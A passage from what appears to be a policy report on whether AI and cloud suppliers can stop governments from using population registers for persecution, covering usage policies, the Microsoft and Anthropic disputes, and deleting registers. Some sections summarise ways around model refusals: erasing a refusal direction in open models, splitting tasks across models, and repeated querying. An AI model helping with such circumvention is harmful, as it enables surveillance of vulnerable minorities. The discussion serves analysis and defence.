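| Cutting off service | The supplier closes an account or disables storage | Bills and usage records, but usually not the files | Move the data first, or order the supplier to continue |

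In February 2025 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts whose users had asked ChatGPT to help debug a surveillance tool. The tool searched Western social media for calls for protests about human rights in China, and the users said its reports went to Chinese authorities. OpenAI could find the users because their requests passed through its own computers.

Military customers usually get more privacy. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes Claude Gov, the version of Anthropic's model for national security agencies. A monitor gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything. Anthropic also can't read the requests, or change or shut down a model once it has delivered it. The order therefore calls the usage policy "a purely contractual limit", so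 it depends on the customer's honesty.

Governments can also compel a supplier to act. Under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, US authorities can require American companies to hand over customer data that they store abroad. If a city hosts its register with a foreign company, its national government may find that company harder to compel, but the company's home government can still do so.

### What the usage policies forbid

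The table summarizes the general policies of four large AI companies as of the end of 2025. Companies revise these policies often, so a buyer should check the version attached to its contract.

| Company | Surveillance that the policy forbids | Room for exceptions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Building face recognition databases without consent, live biometric identification by police in public places, scoring people on their social behavior | National security and intelligence work, if the company approves it |
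| Anthropic | Tracking a person's location or communications without consent, predictive policing, censorship for a government | Separate terms for selected government customers |
| Google | Tracking or monitoring people without their consent | Uses whose public benefit outweighs the harm |
| Meta, for its Llama models | Inferring sensitive facts about people without a legal right to do so | US national security agencies and their contractors, since November 2024 |

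Meta's clause would offer little protection in the example city, because a hostile government can give itself the legal right the clause requires. The clauses based on consent are stricter as written, but the customers most able to persecute people are also the most likely to negotiate an exception. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the US military already allowed offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

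The companies can also loosen or drop their restrictions. In February 2025, Google dropped a seven-year-old pledge not to build surveillance technology that violated international norms. Companies have a financial incentive to make such changes. Barez and colleagues report that Palantir's public contracts in Europe grew from tens of millions of euros in 2016 to hundreds of millions in 2024.

### How reliably models refuse

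Suppliers train a model to refuse harmful requests by showing it examples of them and rewarding answers that decline. The restriction then stays in the model, even when it runs on a network that the supplier can't see.

Such refusals sometimes hinder legitimate work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which declined some of its requests. Anthropic and its partners worked with the agency to fix the problem. Public health agencies need this kind of help, but a hostile agency could request it in the same words.

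Researchers have published little that directly measures whether models refuse to build tools for repression. The usual tests cover crimes by private people. AgentHarm, released in 2024, has 110 tasks in 11 categories, including fraud, harassment and cybercrime, but no category for persecution by a state. Refusal rates ranged from about 1% to more than 80% across models. Today's models may behave differently, and a request from a real government office looks more legitimate than a request to commit fraud.

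A single refusal rate would also mislead a buyer. Suppose a model refuses 90% of requests to guess a resident's religion from a caseworker's notes, and each attempt is independent. A program that asks ten times about each resident would get an answer for 65% of them, and one that asks 44 times would get an answer for 99%. In practice, a model that refuses a request once is more likely to refuse it again, so repeated asking would probably yield fewer answers.

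Repeated refusals matter even less if the government needs the model only once. It can ask for a program that sorts names by likely origin, claiming it is for a study of discrimination, and then keep running it without the supplier. Dasanaike likewise needed the large model only to train the small one.

Trained behavior can also serve a persecutor, because a government that controls a model's training can decide which requests the model refuses. China and Vietnam require chatbots to follow the Communist Party's line on sensitive topics, according to Just Security's *Human Rights at Risk in the Sprint Toward AI Sovereignty*. It cites a November 2025 experiment in which the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek had more information about labor organizing in China than ChatGPT or Gemini, but suppressed more of it.

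### Microsoft and the recorded phone calls

The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported in August 2025 that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The system took in millions of calls a day from Gaza and the West Bank. Much of the material was in a data center in the Netherlands. Intelligence sources told the reporters that the unit had used the calls to prepare airstrikes and to find grounds for arresting people.

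Microsoft had announced in May 2025 that a review had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza. After the articles appeared, it hired an outside law firm and began a second review. It examined its own business records, such as accounts, emails and internal documents, without opening the customer's files. It found support for parts of the reporting, including the storage in the Netherlands and the use of AI services.

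On 25 September Microsoft disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defense ministry. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote that the company did not provide technology "to facilitate mass surveillance of civilians". The company continued other contracts with the Israeli military, including work on cybersecurity.

The unit had already moved the recordings by then. The Guardian reported that it transferred as much as 8,000 terabytes out of the Netherlands in early August, within days of the first article, and that intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military commented. The cutoff came seven weeks after the first article, but copying 8,000 terabytes over a connection of 100 gigabits a second takes only about a week.

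Microsoft's decision still deprived the unit of a supplier and some specialized services, and it set a precedent that other customers will have noticed. But it did not delete the recordings, and it has not been shown to have interrupted the surveillance. The decision also depended on leaks to journalists and protests by Microsoft's staff, because the company's normal controls had missed a very large surveillance archive. The example city's register would be far easier to move than that archive. At one megabyte per resident, it would fill one terabyte, which an ordinary office connection of one gigabit per second could copy in little more than two hours.

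A supplier could block data exports before announcing that it is cutting off service. But an honest city would be right to fear this power, since a supplier could also use it in a billing dispute.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In fall 2025 the defense department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to remove its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

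The dispute about surveillance was partly about whether the law is a sufficient limit. Anthropic argued that AI had changed what surveillance could do "in ways that existing law was not written to address". The Pentagon held that the government, not a contractor, should decide which lawful uses are acceptable. A promise to obey the law adds little protection against capture, as the army's lawful use of census tables in 1942 shows. Anthropic's clause covered only Americans, so it would not have protected a minority in another country.

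At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide its services without the restrictions. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to do so. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

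Other suppliers were more accommodating. The news site Axios had reported days earlier that xAI accepted the "all lawful" standard for classified work. Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement, which allowed use for all lawful purposes. After public criticism, the company added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. The clause brought the agreement closer to what Anthropic had wanted, but it was tied to existing law. In an internal memo, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's promised technical safeguards as "safety theater".

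Anthropic sued under two laws, with different results. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticizing it. The law in that case concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she found that Anthropic did not fit the definition. She noted that the Pentagon kept negotiating after the break, and that an official wrote "we are very close here" the day after the formal designation.

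The D.C. Circuit upheld a separate designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The court applied a broader law from 2018, which covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that the law requires no bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic had argued that it could not switch off a model after delivering it. The judges answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon will need new versions.

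That reasoning applies to more than contract terms. A supplier that openly trains its model to refuse mass surveillance also shapes what the product will do, so the government might call that a supply chain risk too. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law covered only deceptive or subversive acts. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to choose between agreeing to the government's demands and risking designation.

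On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought in late November that the court would probably agree. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, the government's appeal in the California case was also still open in October. Both rulings leave the Pentagon free to buy from other suppliers.

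Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported in June that the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reports that about 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work had left Anthropic by 10 September. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials expected to move the rest by October. The switch therefore took more than six months, even for a customer with a huge budget and a presidential order. But Anthropic kept supplying the old models in the meantime, so the Pentagon did not have to work without them.

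The dispute tested only whether a supplier could keep a restriction in a military contract. The restriction might not have prevented any surveillance, given how little Anthropic could see.

### Ways around a refusal

A government needs only one supplier to agree to provide AI or cloud services, whereas a single refusal stops it when it needs records from several holders. If each of five AI companies has an 80% chance of refusing, independently of the others, the chance that all five refuse is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A shared industry standard would make refusals more consistent, but a single company could still profit by not adopting it.

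Openly released models remove even that obstacle, because nobody can recall a copy. The surveillance tool in OpenAI's February 2025 report appeared to run partly on a version of Meta's Llama. Users can also remove a model's trained refusals. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues compared the internal activity of 13 open models on harmful and harmless requests. They used the average difference to find a single direction in each model's internal calculations, and when they erased it, the models mostly stopped refusing.

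Running an open model takes hardware and a few capable engineers, who could object or leak information. Just Security points out that even "sovereign" AI programs rely on foreign equipment, with Taiwanese companies making 90% of advanced chips. A chipmaker can refuse to sell, but it may have to decide years before anyone knows what the chips will be used for.

The third way to get around these restrictions is to split the work into parts that look harmless. A hostile office could ask one model to tidy addresses, a second to estimate the origins of surnames for an equality audit, and a third to plan efficient routes for home visits. Each request has a legitimate use. In a 2024 study, Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt showed that an attacker could combine a capable model that refuses harmful tasks with a weaker one that doesn't, and succeed far more often than with either alone.

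A supplier could catch some of this misuse by looking at all of a customer's requests together. But it would then be reading the records of people on benefits, and the city would have added one more organization that holds their data. When suppliers promise not to look, as Microsoft and Anthropic did for their government customers, they protect residents' privacy from the supplier but also make it harder to detect misuse by the operator.

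### Private companies as a check on government

The Pentagon's supporters argued mainly that nobody had elected the heads of AI companies. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in April that military control belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company", MeriTalk reported. The concern extends beyond one administration. In 2022 Elon Musk declined a Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite service to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet, so a businessman's judgment limited how a democracy could fight an invasion.

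The government of a supplier's home country can also use the supplier's power against institutions that protect people. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had not suspended its services to the court.

Defenders of supplier restrictions reply that declining to sell something is different from commanding an army. Anthropic acknowledged that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and Judge Henderson described the company's conduct as "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions. This defense is stronger for a fixed rule that both sides sign in advance than for decisions made during an operation. A Pentagon official testified that Anthropic had suggested the department could call to ask for an exception in real time.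 If so, the arrangement would have given the company something closer to a veto.

A supplier's veto is stronger when the customer cannot easily replace it. If five companies offer equally good models, one company's refusal delays a government by a few months and protects few people. If only one company can do the job, its refusal could stop a persecution, but it could equally stop a legitimate defense. No contract can give suppliers the power to block persecution without also letting them block legitimate defense. That is a reason to keep their restrictions few, specific and public, and to let courts review them. It is a weaker reason to make suppliers accept anything a government declares lawful, since that removes one of the few remaining ways for people outside the government to refuse.

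Those people include the suppliers' employees. The docket in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs that OpenAI and Google staff filed in a personal capacity to support Anthropic, although their employers were competing for the work.

### Terms for the example city

The city could use an AI system to draft letters and summarize files. The contract for the system should forbid specific acts, such as inferring a resident's religion or ethnicity, or searching more than 100 files for a personal trait. A ban on "mass surveillance" would leave room for dispute over whether surveillance of 20,000 people in a million qualifies.

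Someone also has to notice when the restrictions are breached. Claude Gov's monitor scores requests without showing them to Anthropic, and the city could use a similar monitor to send the ombudsman the daily number of high-risk requests. The ombudsman could then detect a change in how the system is used without reading anyone's file. A new government could switch the monitor off, but the missing reports would be a warning. To prevent this, secure hardware could release the data only to software that includes the monitor.

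The contract should let the supplier withdraw the AI system without stopping payments to the minority. If one company runs both the AI system and the payments on the same account, cutting off that account would leave the minority without money for food, so the supplier would hesitate to do it.

Before signing, the city can have outsiders send the model several hundred requests that a hostile office might make, some of them disguised. If the model refuses all of 200 requests, it probably complies with fewer than 1.5% of such requests. Even a 1.5% rate could give someone answers about 15,000 residents if they ran a similar request on every file. The city should therefore also limit the system to one file at a time, and only when a caseworker has opened it. A hostile government could still bring in an open model, but it would first have to export the register.

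## Preparing to delete or withdraw data when power changes hands

A hostile government can export a register only while it can reach a readable copy. Officials who see a takeover coming can destroy the data or move them somewhere safe. During the Second World War, community leaders, retreating armies and resistance groups tried both, but most acted late or reached only one of several copies.

### What hiding and burning records achieved

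According to Tammes, the leaders of Denmark's Jewish congregation moved its old files to a regional archive and its current ones to the national archive on 8 September 1943, nine days before German soldiers searched its offices. Because nobody had destroyed the files, the congregation could get them back later.

In Athens, a pro-Nazi student group raided the Jewish community's offices in the summer of 1942, looking for lists of names. The Italian forces occupying the city destroyed the lists when they withdrew after Italy's surrender in September 1943. The Germans told the community to write a new list, but Rabbi Elia Barzilai and the community's board refused. General Stroop then ordered Jews to register at the synagogue and report regularly, and the Germans deported Jews from Athens in March 1944. Destroying the lists therefore gave Jews in Athens six months at most, which helped mainly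 those who used the time to hide. In the former Italian zone of France, where the SS also had no lists, it seized people in the street and deported the circumcised men.

The Dutch registers were harder to destroy because they were large and had duplicates. On 27 March 1943 nine resistance members, six of them in police uniform, entered the Amsterdam registry and sedated the guards. They emptied drawers onto the floor, poured benzene over the papers and set off explosives. Sympathetic firefighters came late and used as much water as they could. According to TracesOfWar's *Raid on the Population Registry of Amsterdam*, the fire still destroyed only 15% of the documents because cards packed tightly in their cabinets didn't burn. Water ruined a few thousand more. The Germans executed 12 people for the attack.

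The disorder after the attack on Amsterdam's population register may have helped more than the fire did. Officials could not use the register for a long time, and clerks in touch with the resistance added false entries during the confusion, according to Anne Frank House's *The Resistance attacks the population register of Amsterdam*.

A false entry in Amsterdam still wasn't safe, because Lentz's inspectorate kept copies of the whole country's identity card records in Kleykamp, a villa in The Hague. In December 1943 a Dutch agent asked London to bomb it. He explained in his telegram, translated in TracesOfWar's *Airraid on Kleykamp*, that without the copies the resistance could falsify the municipal registers, which would "make many persons legal". Six British aircraft attacked on 11 April 1944, on a working afternoon when staff were likely to have the cabinets open. The raid killed 59 people,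 most of them employees, and destroyed less than half of the archive. Fire-resistant cabinets protected much of the rest.

By then the Germans had deported most of their Jewish victims from the Netherlands, although trains kept leaving Westerbork until September 1944. Anne Frank House's *Last raids in Amsterdam* dates the last major roundup in the city, of about 10,000 people, to 29 September 1943. The raid could still help people in hiding, though accounts differ on how much. TracesOfWar considers it less effective than the planners had hoped, while Anne Frank House's *State Inspectorate of Population Registers* credits it with making forgery and hiding much easier. Both could be right, since a policeman who found no record matching a card could no longer tell whether the card was forged or the record had burned. But some of the employees who died in the raid had been secretly altering the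 files to protect people, and the resistance members who wanted the raid didn't know about them.

Forgers also saved people without destroying any archive. The National Holocaust Museum's *Identity Cards and Forgeries* credits Alice Cohn, a German Jewish refugee, with saving hundreds of people by changing photographs and details on identity cards.

### What the Taliban inherited

According to Bajak's *US-built databases a potential tool of Taliban repression*, the United States and its allies spent hundreds of millions of dollars on databases for Afghanistan and built in few safeguards. When the Taliban entered Kabul on 15 August 2021, they took over the buildings that housed several of these databases. Human Rights Watch's *New Evidence that Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans*, from March 2022, is the most detailed public account and covers six systems.

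| System | Who built or paid for it | What it recorded | Evidence of Taliban access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| e-Tazkira, the national identity card | Grand Technology Resources, with US, EU and World Bank money | Religion, ethnicity, tribal links, profession, relatives, biometrics | The state still issues the cards |
| ABIS, a US military database | Northrop Grumman, then Leidos | Biometrics of at least 2.5 million people in Afghanistan, including suspects and people working for the US | Reports of captured handheld scanners |
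| AABIS, its Afghan counterpart | Afghan government, with FBI support | Biometrics of soldiers, police and criminal suspects | Unknown |
| APPS, the army and police payroll | Netlinks, with US money | Addresses, relatives, ethnicity, religion and, from early 2021, AABIS biometrics | Accounts conflict |
| Intelligence agency payroll | The agency, which the US funded | Similar details about its staff | One unnamed former official |
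| Supreme Court payroll | Possibly EU money | Judges' biometrics, addresses, families and cars | Judges believe so |

Some of these systems held far more than their purpose required. An earlier police payroll, which the UN Development Programme created in 2007, recorded names, ranks and bank details but no biometrics. APPS also recorded eye color, the personal details of extended family, and the addresses and jobs of two people who had vouched for each recruit. None of this is needed to pay a salary, although biometrics can help catch people who claim pay for soldiers who don't exist.

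Many Afghans had seen the danger and protected themselves. A former deputy commander registered for his e-Tazkira as a farmer, and five of the six judges whom Human Rights Watch interviewed had not given their profession. The systems' funders had several years' warning, because journalists reported in 2016 and 2017 that Taliban fighters were using biometric scanners to find members of the security forces among bus passengers and then killing them.

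### What the Taliban are known to have used

The strongest first-hand account comes from a former military commander whom the Taliban detained for 12 days in November 2021. They scanned his irises and fingerprints with a HIIDE, an American handheld device he knew from his own service, and told him they would kill him if it confirmed he had been in the military. It found no match, and they eventually let him go. His account is good evidence that the Taliban had a working scanner and wanted to use it, but not that they could search a central database.

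A HIIDE could hold at least several thousand profiles in its own memory, with details such as which US agency a person worked for. A captured device with 5,000 profiles would cover only 0.2% of the people in ABIS. But the profiles included people who worked on US projects nearby, so the device would be most useful in the area where the Taliban found it.

Other accounts are less direct. Judges told Human Rights Watch they had learned from a Telegram group that the Taliban arrested a colleague in Bamiyan at a passport office, reportedly after his fingerprints identified him. Another judge said Taliban members had looked for her at her mother's home, an address she believed only the Supreme Court's system contained. A Taliban commander reportedly boasted of using scanners to tap into national databases, which may have been true or meant only to frighten people.

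The payroll system, APPS, shows how quickly people can come to accept a feared loss of data as fact. In August 2021 MIT Technology Review reported that the scanners gave only limited access to data and that APPS might be the bigger problem, according to Biometric Update's *Greater threats identified for Afghanistan’s highly detailed biometric databases*. Techdirt (2021) wrote that the Afghan government's databases were "almost certainly" under Taliban control. But a former government adviser later told Human Rights Watch that ministry staff had lost access to APPS a week before Kabul fell. His sources, technology officers and a senior Netlinks employee, believed the United States had taken the servers out of the country. An unnamed former official had told a journalist the opposite. Biometric Update's *Evidence of Taliban attempting biometric searches leaves data access unclear* concluded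 that Taliban access to the biometric data was "far from clear".

Human Rights Watch documented the cases of 47 former members of the security forces whom the Taliban killed or forcibly disappeared between 15 August and 31 October 2021, but it does not trace any of them to a database. The Taliban could have identified many of the victims through neighbors, paper files or captured phones.

The same uncertainty was central to a dispute in Britain. In February 2022 a defence official mistakenly sent out a spreadsheet of Afghans who had applied to move to the UK, exposing about 25,000 people, according to Pajhwok Afghan News' *UK Defence Committee blames MoD for leak of 25,000 afghans’ data* (2026). A court ban on reporting the leak lasted until July 2025. The judgment lifting it (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2025) cites a review of the danger, carried out for the government by the retired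 intelligence official Paul Rimmer, which concluded that the Taliban probably already had the key information.

Rimmer also thought that people's links to the former government were probably well known locally (*Rimmer Policy Review*). The defence secretary told parliament that the review had found "little evidence of intent" to conduct a campaign of revenge against former officials (transcript on Parallel Parliament, 2025). Rimmer stressed the uncertainty, and the data as a whole could still pose a high risk even if one more list added little. In a later survey by the charity Refugee Legal Support and two universities, 49 people affected by the leak said a relative or colleague had been killed because of it, though they may not have been able to know the cause.

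If the United States did remove the payroll servers, that was probably the most useful withdrawal of data in the episode. But Human Rights Watch got no substantive answer when it asked, so more than seven months later the people on the payroll still didn't know whether to fear that data. A deletion plan should include telling people what data has been removed, because they may be deciding whether to flee.

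### Who gives the order, and on what sign

The first Afghan provincial capital fell on 6 August 2021, and a plan triggered by that event would have left nine days to act before Kabul fell. The example city should choose unambiguous events as triggers, such as foreign troops crossing a certain river or soldiers closing parliament. If the trigger is "a serious threat to democracy", officials may still be debating whether it has been met when the army arrives.

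Requiring more people to agree also makes mistaken deletion less likely, but it makes deletion harder in a real emergency. Suppose five officials can each order deletion, and each has a 1% chance per year of doing so by mistake. If any one of them can act alone, the chance of a mistaken deletion over 30 years is about 78%. If three have to agree and their mistakes are independent, it falls to about 0.03%, though this is optimistic because a convincing rumor could fool all five at once. In a real emergency, if each official has a 70% chance of responding, the chance of reaching at least one is 99.8%, but the chance of reaching at least three is only 84%.

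Splitting the order into two steps is safer. At the first sign, officials lock the register by shutting down the servers and removing the key, which they can reverse the next morning if the report was wrong. They destroy the key only at a second sign, such as the fall of the city. Ukraine's justice ministry used this kind of lock on the day of Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, when it suspended access to the state registers, and later reopened them in stages.

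Whoever gives the final order to delete or withdraw data should be out of reach of those taking power. In Afghanistan, the Taliban reportedly detained two senior employees of a company that maintained one of the systems, to force the company to keep supporting it. The company refused. Staff who cannot restore the data have less to give up under threat, though their captors may not believe them.

### Destroying a key instead of a file

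Overwriting the example city's one-terabyte register at 150 megabytes per second takes nearly two hours for each copy, and some modern drives keep old data in places that ordinary overwriting misses. Encryption offers a faster method:

1. The city encrypts each group of fields, such as addresses or caseworkers' notes, with a separate key.
2. It encrypts those keys with a master key, which it keeps in a tamper-resistant chip.
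3. To delete everything, the chip erases the master key, which takes a fraction of a second.

Destroying an encryption key makes every file that depended on it unreadable, including encrypted backups that nobody can find. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology accepts this method, called cryptographic erasure, if the owner encrypted the data from the start and destroys every copy of the key. A spare key in a safe would defeat it, as would a running server that still has the key in memory, so staff must also cut the power. If the city uses a threshold key that requires shares from five of seven holders, any three holders can disable it by destroying their shares.

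With separate keys, the city can delete the most dangerous data first. It could destroy the keys for preferred language, birthplace, notes and face templates, but keep those for names, bank accounts and entitlements so that payments continue. A false alarm would then do much less harm. But the list of names would remain, and if the city also kept addresses for sending letters, a classifier could still guess who belongs to the minority.

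### Listing the copies and rehearsing

The attackers at Kleykamp and in Amsterdam faced two sets of records about the same people. A modern register has more, and destroying the city's key affects only the copies that depend on it.

| Copy | Holder | What the city has to arrange |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main database and nightly backups | City | Encrypt both from the start |
| Database on rented servers | Software supplier | Make sure the supplier never has the key |
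| Address changes | National health service | Stop the nightly feed, since the city cannot recall old entries |
| Research extracts and test copies | Universities and contractors | Set an expiry date and give each copy its own key |
| Spreadsheets and printed lists | Caseworkers | Block exports and shred paper weekly |

Even with a good list of the copies, a city may fail to destroy them all. If there are eight copies and the city has a 95% chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying all eight is about 66%. ICE missed copies of the Medicaid file even though it had only its own computers to search.

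The city can rehearse on a duplicate system filled with invented residents. One team gives the order on a Sunday night, when the usual staff are away, and a second team then tries to recover any names. The exercise should also check that payments continue after a partial deletion and that a locked register opens again. The Amsterdam group planned its raid carefully and got firefighters to help, but apparently didn't know that tightly packed cards burn poorly, which it could have learned by setting fire to a single drawer of cards beforehand.

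### Keeping a linking file or a whole register abroad

Seltzer and Anderson describe a survey that divided its data into three files: answers without names, identifying details, and a "bridge" that matched them. The researchers kept the bridge in a foreign country, where domestic courts could not order its release. For the example city's 1,000,000 residents, a bridge of random codes would be only about 32 megabytes. Anyone who seized the other two files would have names and answers but no direct way to match them.

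This works only if the answers don't identify people on their own. If they include birth date, sex and ward, a government can match about 84% of them to the names without the bridge. The arrangement also suits a survey better than a benefits office, which would need the bridge every time it opened a file.

Estonia's "data embassy" in Luxembourg is meant to preserve data rather than delete it. Under a 2017 agreement, Estonia keeps copies of essential databases there, including its population and land registers, on servers with legal protection similar to an embassy's. If an invader took Tallinn, the Estonian state could still establish who its citizens were and who owned which house. However, the invader would still have the originals, because the data embassy does not erase them.

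A country could combine the two approaches by keeping an encrypted copy abroad and destroying the key at home. A false alarm would then cause days of disruption instead of a permanent loss. The agreement with the host would have to specify whose orders count during an occupation, since captors could force a minister to ask for the data. The host could also leak the data, as Britain did with its list of Afghan applicants.

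### What people lose with the record

People use the same registers to prove that they are owed a pension, own a house or belong to a country. Afghanistan has issued 18.3 million e-Tazkira digital IDs, but cost, access and paperwork make it hard for millions of people returning from abroad to get one (McConvey, 2026, *Afghanistan issues 18.3M digital IDs as returnees face documentation barriers*). Destroying the register would put many more people in their position.

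Britain destroyed old landing cards in 2010, partly on data protection grounds. The cards recorded the arrival of Caribbean migrants who had come legally decades earlier. When the government later demanded proof of their status, some lost jobs or medical care, and some were deported. The Home Office disputed how much the cards would have helped, but former staff said they had used them to confirm when people arrived.

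If the example city deleted everything by mistake and had no copy, re-enrolling 1,000,000 residents at 20 minutes each would take about 333,000 hours, or a year's work for 168 clerks. People would go without money in the meantime. A hostile foreign state might therefore want to trigger the deletion plan. In December 2024, a cyberattack that Ukraine blamed on Russia knocked out the justice ministry's registers, and restoring them all took weeks.

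The city can reduce the harm by giving residents signed credentials or paper certificates in advance, so that someone whose record is gone can still prove an entitlement. The certificate shouldn't mention the trait that put its holder in danger.

Deletion can protect perpetrators too. Seltzer and Anderson point out that population data have been important evidence in prosecutions for human rights abuses. As East Germany's government collapsed in 1989 and 1990, officers of the Stasi, its secret police, shredded and tore up files until citizens occupied their offices to stop them. A rule that lets officials destroy records when they lose power could also let them destroy evidence of abuses. The plan should therefore cover only listed data about residents, and never logs of officials' actions.

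### Why deletion suits an invasion better than an election

An invasion has a visible start, and few people would expect officials to preserve a register for the invader. A coup is harder to identify, because its leaders may control the ministries and claim to be the lawful government within hours, but soldiers in parliament are still a clear sign. In both cases the new rulers may need months to rebuild the destroyed records, as in Athens, and people can use that time to leave.

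An elected government that becomes hostile gradually may never give such a sign. Its officials also usually have no right to delete data the government wants. In the United States, willfully destroying a federal record can bring up to three years in prison, and agencies may normally discard records only under schedules approved by the National Archives. Someone who erases a register because they distrust the election winner is defying a lawful government, even if that distrust later proves correct.

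New York City tried to prepare within the law. In 2014 it created an identity card that undocumented immigrants could get, and the law let the city destroy its copies of applicants' documents at the end of 2016, before the next president took office. After Donald Trump won the election, two Republican state legislators sued to save the files. A judge ordered the city to keep them while he considered the case, then ruled for the city in April 2017, more than two months after the inauguration. Meanwhile, the city had decided, without needing an emergency order, to stop keeping copies of new applicants' documents.

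The example city's best protection against a gradual change is therefore a short retention limit, enforced every day no matter who is in office. Once someone sues over the register, a court can freeze deletion for months, and during that time a national government could obtain the files. It can also order residents to fill in the same form again.
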